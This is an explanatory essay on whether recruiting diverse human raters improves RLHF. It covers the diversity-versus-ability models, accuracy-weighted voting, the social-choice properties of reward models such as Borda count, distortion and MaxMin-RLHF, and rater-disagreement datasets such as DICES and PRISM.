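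Hong and Page also prove that a large enough random team will outperform a team of the best individuals drawn from a large enough population. The proof assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that whenever one solver gets stuck another can find an improvement, and that there is a single best solver.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, replies that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs a further assumption that no two solutions have the same value, and even then its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions. She illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by rolling the die 50 times almost certainly contains all six solvers, who together always find the best solution. A team of the 50 best solvers from 10,000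 rolls is almost certainly 50 copies of the same solver, which by assumption do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares a complete team with 50 copies of one person, which no employer could hire.

Thompson also thinks the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity, since randomness is a familiar way to improve algorithms. When she built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She adds that the measure only counts disagreements between lists of numbers, so one could equally call it hostility and conclude that employers should hire people who dislike each other.

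Other researchers have answered parts of Thompson's critique. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but values her discussion of randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the diversity interpretation and blames the confusion on unclear measures of diversity. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, tested whether diversity helps without randomness. Hong and Page's measure treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although the two solvers take the same three steps in a different order. Grim and colleagues built teams non-randomly to cover as many different steps as possible, and these teams clearly beat random ones.

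That seems a good answer to the objection about randomness, but the theorem is still close to a restatement of its assumptions. Romaniega shows how much depends on them by proving an opposite theorem, in which ability trumps diversity. In this version, nobody on the able team makes a solution worse, while one member of the diverse team does so in one situation. Members can also now disagree, which ends the search. Under these assumptions, the able team does better. That result also follows closely from its assumptions, so it is more useful as a warning about such theorems than as an argument for experts.

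### When the experts win

Grim and colleagues question whether the "best" solvers are experts. They first repeated the simulation with teams of nine on 1,000 random landscapes, their term for the circles of values, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. But the best solvers on one landscape were no better than average on another. Steps of 4 and 12 appeared in all of the top nine lists on one landscape and in none of them on the next two. These solvers had been lucky, whereas an expert should also do well on new questions of the same kind.

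In a random landscape, the value of a solution is unrelated to the values of its neighbours. In many real problems, though, similar solutions have similar values. A doctor who finds that a dose works fairly well can usually expect a slightly different dose to have a similar effect. Grim and colleagues therefore made the landscapes smoother by setting random values only at intervals and drawing straight lines between them. The same solvers then tended to do well on every landscape of a given smoothness, which makes it more reasonable to call them experts.

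Teams of the best individuals won once the average interval exceeded about four points, but only by a small margin. At an average interval of six, they averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.756 for random teams. Diverse teams won again when the solvers had longer steps to choose from. Very roughly, they did better whenever the longest available step was at least three times the average interval.

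Diversity beats expertise in some of these models and loses in others, depending on the problem and on how many methods are available for solving it. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models and concluded that the models don't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

### Models of raters who work alone

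The team in Hong and Page's simulation improves one solution by passing it around, whereas RLHF raters usually judge finished answers without seeing each other's work. Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* also cites a proof by Weymark that Hong and Page's type of model doesn't apply when there are only two options, as in a pairwise comparison. The model would better fit feedback in which one person edits an answer and the next person edits the result.

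*Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared chains of people who each built on the previous person's solution with people who worked separately, after which the best solution was selected. Which method worked better depended on people's skill and the complexity of the problem. Selecting the best solution is easy when someone can measure its quality, but developers collect ratings largely because they can't measure the quality of a model's responses.

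Condorcet's theorem, Page's identity and at least one version of Duijf's own model apply to isolated raters. In that version, each of nine people consults five sources of information, adopts the view that most of them support, and then votes. The experts are the people with the most reliable sources, but they tend to share those sources and so make the same mistakes. Members of a diverse team share as few sources as possible.

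If four sources are 90% reliable and the rest are no better than coin tosses, experts who consult the good sources will do better. If those four are 60% reliable and the rest 59%, the experts' advantage is negligible, and the harm from relying on the same sources outweighs it. In Duijf's main simulations, with 13 or 17 sources, diverse teams were more accurate when the sources' average reliability was 70% or 75%. Teams of experts were more accurate when it was 55% or 60%, and slightly more accurate at 65%. Any two experts disagreed only 6% to 25% of the time, and a team of nine was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the best expert alone.

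The same group almost always won, whether people shared all their evidence or only voted. This gives some support to collecting ratings from a varied pool of people who don't confer, provided they already know something about the question. In Duijf's model, experts do better on questions where most people are close to guessing, which may include many of the hard medical or scientific questions that people ask language models.

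### What happens with people

The experiment closest to ordinary rating work concerns news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans to judge 207 articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for fact-checking. The participants read only the headline and first sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched the articles. The average ratings of small crowds, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, agreed with the professionals about as well as the professionals agreed with each other. The correlation among the professionals was 0.62, so matching their level of agreement was not a very demanding standard.

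The participants worked alone, as raters do, and averaging their judgments clearly helped. It is less clear that political balance helped, because the main comparison was between lay crowds and professional fact-checkers, not between balanced and unbalanced crowds. Individuals who favoured the Democrats, knew more about politics or did better on a test of reflective thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. A balanced crowd's good performance therefore doesn't show that including people who are individually less accurate improved its judgments.

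*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) had less encouraging results. Ordinary people and professional fact-checkers evaluated 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication, giving 12,883 individual evaluations. Neither simple voting rules nor machine-learning models trained on the crowd's answers matched the professionals, and both worked best when limited to respondents who knew a lot about politics. New stories may be harder to judge because people have had little time to learn about them, which would fit Duijf's finding that experts do better when sources are unreliable.

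In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) studied people who do interact by analysing millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much they contributed to liberal and conservative articles, and checked this measure with a survey. Articles edited by a balanced mix of liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than those edited by people with similar politics. The pattern was clearest for political articles but also appeared in science articles.

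The mixed teams had longer debates on the articles' discussion pages and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies. This looks much like Longino's account of criticism under shared standards, and it supports González Barman and colleagues' proposal for partisan raters who discuss their ratings, but not the use of partisan raters who rate without discussion. The study was observational, however. Editors choose what to work on, and important articles may attract both committed partisans and more careful work, so statistical controls can't fully establish that the mix of editors made the articles better.

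Studies of workplace teams are much more numerous, but their results are less dramatic. *The Diversity Gap*, a review of diversity's value for knowledge, reports that measured effects are sometimes positive but often absent or negative. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich et al., 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity (differences in how people think) all correlated positively with performance on average, but each correlation was below 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation in performance. The relationship was somewhat stronger for complex tasks and creative ones.

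Measuring performance can also introduce bias. Van Dijk and colleagues (2012), in *Defying conventional wisdom*, combined 146 studies and attributed much of the apparent difference between the effects of demographic and job-related diversity on team performance to subjective ratings. Demographically diverse teams were at less of a disadvantage when performance was measured objectively.

These averages don't apply directly to RLHF. Hong and Page themselves warned that teams with varied identities often have more conflict, communicate less well and trust each other less. Raters who never meet avoid those problems but also miss the benefits of discussion. The averages are still evidence against the idea that diversity reliably produces large gains in accuracy. They also give a developer little reason to expect harm from a varied team.

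Part of the disappointment may come from using "diversity" to mean different things. Hong and Page's theorem is about diversity in methods of solving problems, which they explicitly distinguish from diversity in race, gender or age. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people often associate different concepts of diversity with different reasons for valuing it, and that confusing the concepts leads to unjustified conclusions. If a company recruits raters of every age from the same university course, its pool may be very diverse in age but not in problem-solving methods, because the raters have all had the same training.

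### Weighting raters by accuracy

If some raters are more accurate than others, a simple majority wastes information. Suppose that two answers are equally likely to be correct, that mistakes in either direction are equally bad, and that raters err independently. A vote from a rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of her answer by p / (1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best rule gives each vote a weight of

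w = log(p / (1 − p))

and chooses the answer with the higher total. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in 1982.

With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Rater's accuracy | Weight of her vote |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

One rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, but not six. A rater who only guesses gets zero weight. One who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, because her choice of A is evidence for B.

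Weighting feedback can make a very mixed pool of trainers useful. In an experiment, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) used a Bayesian method to combine feedback from trainers of varying skill and reliability. González Barman and colleagues report that this made reinforcement learning more accurate and robust, even with some unreliable trainers. The experiment seems to be better evidence for estimating each trainer's reliability than for choosing a mixed pool.

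A developer never observes p directly, so it has to test raters on questions whose answers it believes it knows. Mistakes in those answers can silence the people whom pluralism is meant to include. Suppose a disabled rater correctly judges 90% of answers about disability. The developer's answer key comes from the majority of a mostly non-disabled pool, and the key is wrong on 60% of these questions. She will match it only 42% of the time. Her weight should be 2.20, but the formula gives her −0.32, so each time she objects to a demeaning speech, the system counts her objection slightly in the speech's favour.

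Even with a correct key, if the developer gives each rater one weight for all subjects, someone who scores 55% on a general test will have a weight of 0.20 on every subject, including the one she knows best. Separate weights for each subject would be better, but they need many more test questions. On a 20-question test, a rater whose true accuracy is 70% could easily score 60% or 80%, which would give her a weight of 0.41 or 1.39.

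The formula also assumes independent errors. If 90 raters share a bias, their votes largely repeat one another, so counting each at full weight exaggerates what they know. A rater with different information should then have more influence than her accuracy alone would give her. This is a good reason to keep some unusual raters who have only average test scores, but not raters who are guessing.

Romaniega proposes a compromise for voting that gives everyone a weight of at least 1 and gives more to people who reason better, as far as anyone can measure this. A similar floor in RLHF would prevent negative weights and keep every rater in the pool. But a weight of 1 has very little effect if most other raters have a weight of 5. A developer should also check which groups are near the floor, and have people from those groups examine the answer key before concluding that the groups are poor judges.

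*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating a quantity, and ability mattered more for solving difficult technical or mathematical problems. A crowd may therefore be quite good at estimating how many shops closed, but it would be poor at checking a proof.

### Which ratings have a correct answer

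All these models assume that one answer is correct, or at least that everyone would rank the answers the same way if they knew enough. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* criticises this assumption even for science, because scientists sometimes disagree about the value of an approach they all understand.

Some rating tasks have correct answers, such as judging whether a response about a medicine states the dose on the label or whether a summary adds claims that aren't in the original. Predictions also have correct answers, though the developer may have to wait for them. If raters disagree about whether instructions will help people assemble a shelf, the developer can give the instructions to some people and see whether they help.

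The question of how many wheelchair users would find the speech about Priya demeaning also has a correct answer, which a developer could find by surveying them. Whether a model should avoid a speech that a third of them dislike is a separate question. The jury theorem applies to it only if there is a moral fact that raters tend to get right. Where people simply want different things, a developer needs a defensible rule for combining their preferences.

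A single click often combines a judgment about facts with a judgment about values. Someone who prefers the answer in favour of car-free streets may believe its figures about shops, share its priorities, or both. If a developer wants varied raters to improve accuracy, it should ask them separately whether the figures are correct. Otherwise the majority's values can hide its factual mistakes, and combining the ratings won't correct them even if the raters' errors about the shops are independent.

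## Mathematical results on combining conflicting preferences

Training a single reward model on all raters' comparisons combines their preferences by a particular rule, usually one that the developers didn't consciously choose. The rule is well understood, and it doesn't make a model trained on varied raters give varied answers.

### A reward model as a voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on raters with different preferences ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it.

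Take three new answers to the question about car-free streets. Answer A favours expanding them everywhere, B favours expanding them with exemptions for people with limited mobility, and C favours keeping the present access. Suppose 55% of raters rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. The average points are:

- A: 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 = 1.10
- B: 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45
- C: 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

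B wins, although a majority prefers A to B, so it is not quite right to call RLHF majority rule. The description is accurate when there are only two answers, because RLHF and majority rule then agree. It also fits many real pipelines, because developers often reduce each pair to a majority verdict before training, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests here, so a small step in preparing the data changes the winner from B to A.

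Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rates against its rivals add up to the same total as its real win rates. B, for example, wins 45% of comparisons with A and 100% with C, a total of 1.45, which is also its average number of points. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted total, so the answer with the most points must end up with the highest score.

In the example, if A's score is set at 0, the best-fitting scores overall are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The reward model then predicts that 37% of raters will prefer A to B, when 55% do. More data wouldn't correct this error, because no single scale fits all three contests.

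Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower, stronger support. Critics say this rewards blandness. But compromises don't always win. In the earlier example of partisan raters split 55 to 45, the balanced answer was everybody's second choice and scored 1.00, behind the majority's favourite at 1.10. B does better because it is also the first choice of 45% of the raters.

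B's win also depends on C, which nobody ranks first and everybody ranks below B. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have come out ahead by 0.20. The rankings would still make sense even if C were the same answer as B in clumsier words. Language models produce many such near-copies, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the scores can then depend on how many versions of each answer are in the sample. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. This requires a definition of resemblance, and it isn't obvious whether "expand with exemptions" is a version of A or of C.

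All this assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every answer, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that it can therefore rank an answer above one that every rater prefers. As a crude, invented example, suppose a reward model can only reward or penalize length. All the raters like a ten-sentence answer best, then a one-sentence answer, then a two-sentence answer. The best fit is to reward length, which ranks the two-sentence answer above the one-sentence answer. Real reward models can track much more than length, so a failure this obvious is unlikely.

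### How tuning sharpens a split

As the first example of car-free streets showed, tuning can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives the general formula, which covers any number of answers and assumes that tuning works perfectly:

probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the answer's score and β is again the weight of the drift penalty. When two answers are equally likely before tuning and a share p of raters prefers one, the tuned model gives that answer at odds of (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) to 1.

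| Raters who prefer the answer | How often the model gives it at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

How often the tuned model gives an answer also depends on the starting model. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that the starting model gives 10% of the time, the tuned model gives it 14% of the time at β = 1 and 87% of the time at β = 0.1.

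In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people would. Setting β to 1 achieves this for two answers that start out equally likely, but not in general. In the example with three answers about streets, again equally likely at the start, 55% of the raters wanted A, 45% wanted B and nobody wanted C, but the tuned model at β = 1 gives A 33% of the time, B 55% and C 12%. At β = 0.1, it gives B more than 99% of the time, and would do so even if each of the 100 raters came from a different country.

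### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much she cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their comparisons train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly harms the students who need the money.

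Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 50. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 9.2 units, but users vote against it 80 to 20. If the 20% gained only 2 units each, mentioning it would produce an average loss of 0.4 units, and the vote would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

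More reassuringly, they also show that the reward model ranks answers by average benefit if the differences between raters are like random noise, with the same spread for every answer. The ranking can go wrong when a few people care far more than others about a particular answer, as with the grant. These are the cases that advocates of rater pluralism worry about most.

Measuring the intensity of preferences wouldn't settle how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A rater enraged by same-sex weddings may care more about an answer than a couple planning such a wedding. It is also hard to say what it means for one person's 50 units to be larger than another's 1, and any common scale builds in a moral judgment about whose concerns are serious.

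Still, developers could learn more than they do. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. For example, if each rater judges two very similar pairs, indifferent raters will be consistent about half the time, while raters with strong views will nearly always be consistent. The time a rater takes to choose also gives some indication of how strong the preference is. Two comparisons per rater are not expensive, but the developer has to record which ones came from the same person.

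### How much average benefit is lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much users can lose because comparisons leave out intensity. It uses "distortion", a term from social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for combining preferences. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best average utility that any permitted model could achieve and the average utility of the model that the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of the benefit they could have had.

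Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each rater chooses between answers by her own Bradley-Terry formula. Here, k measures how reliably raters pick the answer they like better. (They call it β, but it is unrelated to the drift penalty.) At k = 4.6, a rater has a 99% chance of picking an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0.

The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a simple population. At k = 4.6, about 19% of people get utility 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. The other 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The first group chooses A 99% of the time, while the second group's preference against A is so weak that they still choose it 39% of the time. As a result, every contest is a 50–50 tie. A's average utility is about 0.19 and every other answer's is about 0.08, but the votes give no way to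 tell which answer is A. The people who prefer A have ten times as much at stake as the others, but each of them moves the vote only about four times as far from a tie.

When each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is about 2.34 at k = 4.6. Gölz and colleagues show that one method achieves this limit. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers look for a mix of answers that would at least tie, on average, with any other mix in a vote among the raters. Ordinary RLHF does worse. Without a limit on drift, its distortion at k = 4.6 could be as high as about 5.5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in k.

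The exponential case depends on an unusual combination of conditions. Suppose k = 10 and there are three answers. Nearly all raters get utility 0.1 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C, while three in 10,000 get utility 1 from B and 0 from the others. Nearly every comparison involves C, which beats both A and B almost every time. Because of the few raters who prefer it, B wins slightly more of its comparisons with C than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. But the starting model almost never writes C, and the drift limit prevents tuning from changing that. Tuning can therefore only favor A or B, and it favors B, even though B's average utility is more than 300 times lower than A's.

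Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reach a much more favorable conclusion in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". For a version of RLHF that caps the scores, they find that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model tends to write. If the two match, the distortion grows only in proportion to k, as the best possible distortion does. If they don't, the loss grows with the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale.

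The two papers are compatible. The bad example needs C to dominate the comparisons while hardly ever appearing in the starting model's answers. Gölz and colleagues explicitly left the matched case open, and Oko and colleagues largely resolved it. Developers should therefore have raters compare answers from the model that is about to be tuned, since comparing answers from other companies' models or an old version risks the mismatch that causes the problem.

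"Decent" is also a weak guarantee, because it holds only up to a constant factor and concerns average utility. A model that gives 90 people everything they want and ten people nothing can have a distortion of 1, if no other model would have a higher average. Nash learning doesn't protect minorities either. In the example about streets, A beats both of its rivals by 55 to 45, so without a drift penalty the method gives A every time. It mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. If three equal groups ranked the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, so the model would give each answer a third of the time.

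### Remedies and whom they favour

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives priority to the worst-served group. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes it as learning a mixture of reward models and then pursuing an egalitarian objective. Suppose the Borda points are each rater's utilities. If the model always gives B, the 55% get 1 each and the 45% get 2. If it gives A a third of the time and B two-thirds, both groups average 1.33, which is the best possible result for the worse-off group.

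Group size does not affect that calculation, so the model would give the same mix even if the smaller group were 1% of the raters, a result some people will find admirable and others absurd. The calculation also gives a lot of influence to any small group with hateful preferences, unless the developer excludes those preferences beforehand.

A less obvious problem is how to tell which group is worst off. Comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores. Adding 1 to all the scores of the 45% doesn't change the reward model's predictions, but it makes that group look better off, so the best mix for the worse-off group becomes two-thirds A and one-third B. Adding 2 instead makes the best mix all A. Comparisons can't determine the right zero point, so the developer has to choose one, and that choice partly decides the outcome.

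Siththaranjan and colleagues propose another remedy, distributional preference learning, which learns a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean and a spread, and a wide spread is a sign that raters disagreed or used different criteria. Comparisons of a single pair can't determine the spread, because a 60–40 vote fits a gap of 0.25 between the means with a combined spread of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The reward model has to infer the spread from comparisons with other answers.

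Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on data in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They measured how often reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. A model that learned a distribution of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by roughly the worst 1% of that range, did so 13.4% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. The conflict in this data came from the instructions given to raters, so the result is weak evidence about how the method handles disagreement between raters from different backgrounds. Judging answers by their worst scores is also a moral choice, because it gives a near-veto to whoever objects most. That seems right for instructions on making a weapon, but it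 would make a model useless on any topic that somebody finds offensive.

A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group or each person. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* points out that this makes the trade-offs transparent, because someone has to combine the scores openly, but gives each model less data to learn from. Combining the scores raises all the questions above again. The developer can avoid them only by keeping the scores separate and giving different users different answers.

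Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how much adapting answers to the user's group can help. If half of users get utility 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half have the reverse preferences, any single policy averages 0.5, while one that can adapt to the user's group averages 1. Real groups overlap, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations of membership, far too many to train a model for each. Brodkey and colleagues give an algorithm that trains one model and matches the best possible worst-case distortion for every named group at once. It still needs enough raters from each group, so for the same precision, the total pool must be about ten times as large for a group that makes up 2% of it as for one that makes up 20%.

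Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on simulated comparisons based on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case, however, because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. Like local models, the method does little for third parties such as Priya.

Models that adapt to groups also need to be checked on each group separately. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swapped the two groups' answers would misrepresent both and still match the overall 50–50 split.

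Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. The theory won't pick a rule for them, but it does show what they are choosing between. Here is what several rules do with the same 100 raters:

| Rule | Answers about car-free streets | Whom or what it favours |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, β = 0.1 | B, over 99% of the time | Broad acceptability |
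| Majority verdict on each pair, then training | A ranked first | The majority in each contest |
| Nash learning, no drift penalty | A every time | Whatever no rival can outvote |
| MaxMin-RLHF, Borda points as utilities, no drift penalty | A one-third, B two-thirds | The worst-served group |
| Favourite answer of a rater drawn at random | A 55%, B 45% | An equal chance for each rater |
| Separate models for the two groups | A for the 55%, B for the 45% | Each group's own preferences |

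The raters are the same in every row. A developer who recruits a varied pool and leaves the aggregation rule to the software has chosen the raters but not how to combine their preferences.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Kenneth Arrow proved the most famous theorem in social choice in 1951. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single consistent ranking. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

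- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the final ranking.
- How two options rank against each other depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

This result applies to a single reward model trained on comparisons, because its scores put the answers in one order. With enough data and flexibility, such a model meets the conditions on unanimity and dictatorship but violates the condition that the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. That is why adding C, which nobody ranked first, put B ahead of A.

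Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem in the 1970s. If a rule chooses one winner and at least three options can win, either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that RLHF gives raters an incentive to misreport. In the streets example, the 55% could get their favourite by pretending to prefer C to B. The points would then be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B. If the 45% expected this, they could block A by claiming to like C best and B second. C would then win with 1.45 points, although all 100 raters think it is worse than B.

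Contractors who each see only a few pairs and know nothing about the other raters can't do this very well, but an organised campaign using a chatbot's approve and reject buttons might.

Neither theorem is an argument against varied raters. Arrow's applies to any pool in which two people might rank three answers differently, including one made up entirely of a company's own staff. The theorems show that a developer has to give something up, but some losses are much easier to accept than others, and the theorems do not show that every rule is equally bad or that the choice between them is arbitrary.

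These theorems also rest on assumptions that don't always hold. Arrow allowed people to have any rankings. But suppose everybody's preferences fit on one scale, and each person likes answers less the further they are from that person's favourite. Majority votes then never form a cycle. The streets example is like this, with a scale that runs from the most car-free streets to the fewest. Arrow's theorem also uses only rankings, so it wouldn't apply to a method that could measure and compare how much people care. And it requires one ranking for everyone, which a model that adapts to its users doesn't need. An answer that lays out several views doesn't by itself avoid the theorem, because raters can rank it like any other option.

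A language model can also choose among answers at random, which changes what a voting rule must do to encourage honesty. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if a rule may use chance, never rewards misreporting and never chooses an option that everybody thinks is worse than another, it must draw a person at random and choose that person's favourite. If every rater is equally likely to be drawn, the result is distributional pluralism. When 55% of raters prefer A and 45% prefer B, the model gives A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. This lottery is fair, but it never gives an answer that everyone ranks second, and if 5% of raters favour an abusive answer, users will get that answer 5% of the time.

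## Surveys of raters: who disagrees, and about what

Recruiting raters by background can change the outcome of a vote only if people from different groups tend to prefer different answers. Researchers can test whether they do by having people from varied backgrounds judge the same answers. Most datasets can't be used for this because they contain only three to five ratings of each item and little information about the raters.

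### DICES and PRISM

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had an unusually large number of people judge the same chatbot conversations for safety. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. For the main dataset, 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups each judged all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy. The researchers dropped 19 people for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgments of each conversation. A second dataset has 60 to 70 judgments of each of 990 conversations, from raters in India and the United States.

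In the main dataset, just over 60% of the judgments were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues report a lot of disagreement, and say that some demographic traits mattered more than others. But their statistical comparison of ethnic groups measured agreement within each group, so it doesn't show that the groups reached different verdicts. The result also depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a standard index of reliability, while white raters agreed most when the measure was the share who chose their group's most common answer.

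The groups are also small, with 23 Black and 25 white raters in the dataset. If opinion is evenly divided, the difference between these two groups on a single conversation has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so only a very large gap could be distinguished from chance.

The raters differed much more clearly from the company's own safety experts, who write the guidelines for such work. The experts disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. They judged 30% unsafe that the majority called safe, and 4% safe that the majority called unsafe. This doesn't show who was right, because the experts may have known about dangers that the raters missed, or they may have applied company rules that few users share. It also isn't evidence for a varied pool of raters, because a pool of very similar people might have differed from the experts just as much.

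Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants from much more of the world for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something that divides their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample includes groups matched to the British and American censuses, but all the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample as a whole leans white, Western and educated.

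Some models ranked much higher in one region than in another. Compared with the overall ranking, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. These shifts are hard to interpret because chance alone can move a model several places. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were nearly tied.

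Participants also wrote their own prompts, so most of them scored answers that nobody else saw. A model could score badly in one region because of what people there asked about. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more than people anywhere else. Kirk and colleagues tested links between personal traits and topics and found that 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Developers who want varied preference data may therefore need to vary who writes the prompts as well as who rates the answers.

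### Letting different panels choose the model

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if different groups chose one model for everybody. In each run, a random panel picked the model its members had rated highest on average. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members drawn from a census-matched sample. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. They then checked how well the chosen model suited both the whole sample and the people outside the panel's group.

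Small panels were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. In the American sample, all-male panels also chose worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels appeared to choose better than representative panels for the population as a whole, which is awkward for advocates of representation. But they appeared to choose worse for people who weren't white, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

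Participants in the American sample chose the most popular model about 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. No panel could therefore have picked a single model that pleased everyone. This seems a better argument for offering people several models than for changing who chooses one.

The panels in these simulations chose between finished models. In RLHF, the reward model and the drift penalty come between the ratings and the answers, so the simulations don't show how different a model would be if it had been trained on one of these groups' ratings.

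### How well background predicts a rating

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of demographic differences in three datasets in which several people judged whether the same text was offensive. For each text, they calculated how much of the variation between raters a single trait, such as gender or country, could account for. It was at most 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 6.2% in D3CODE, whose raters come from 21 countries. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Overall, raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time.

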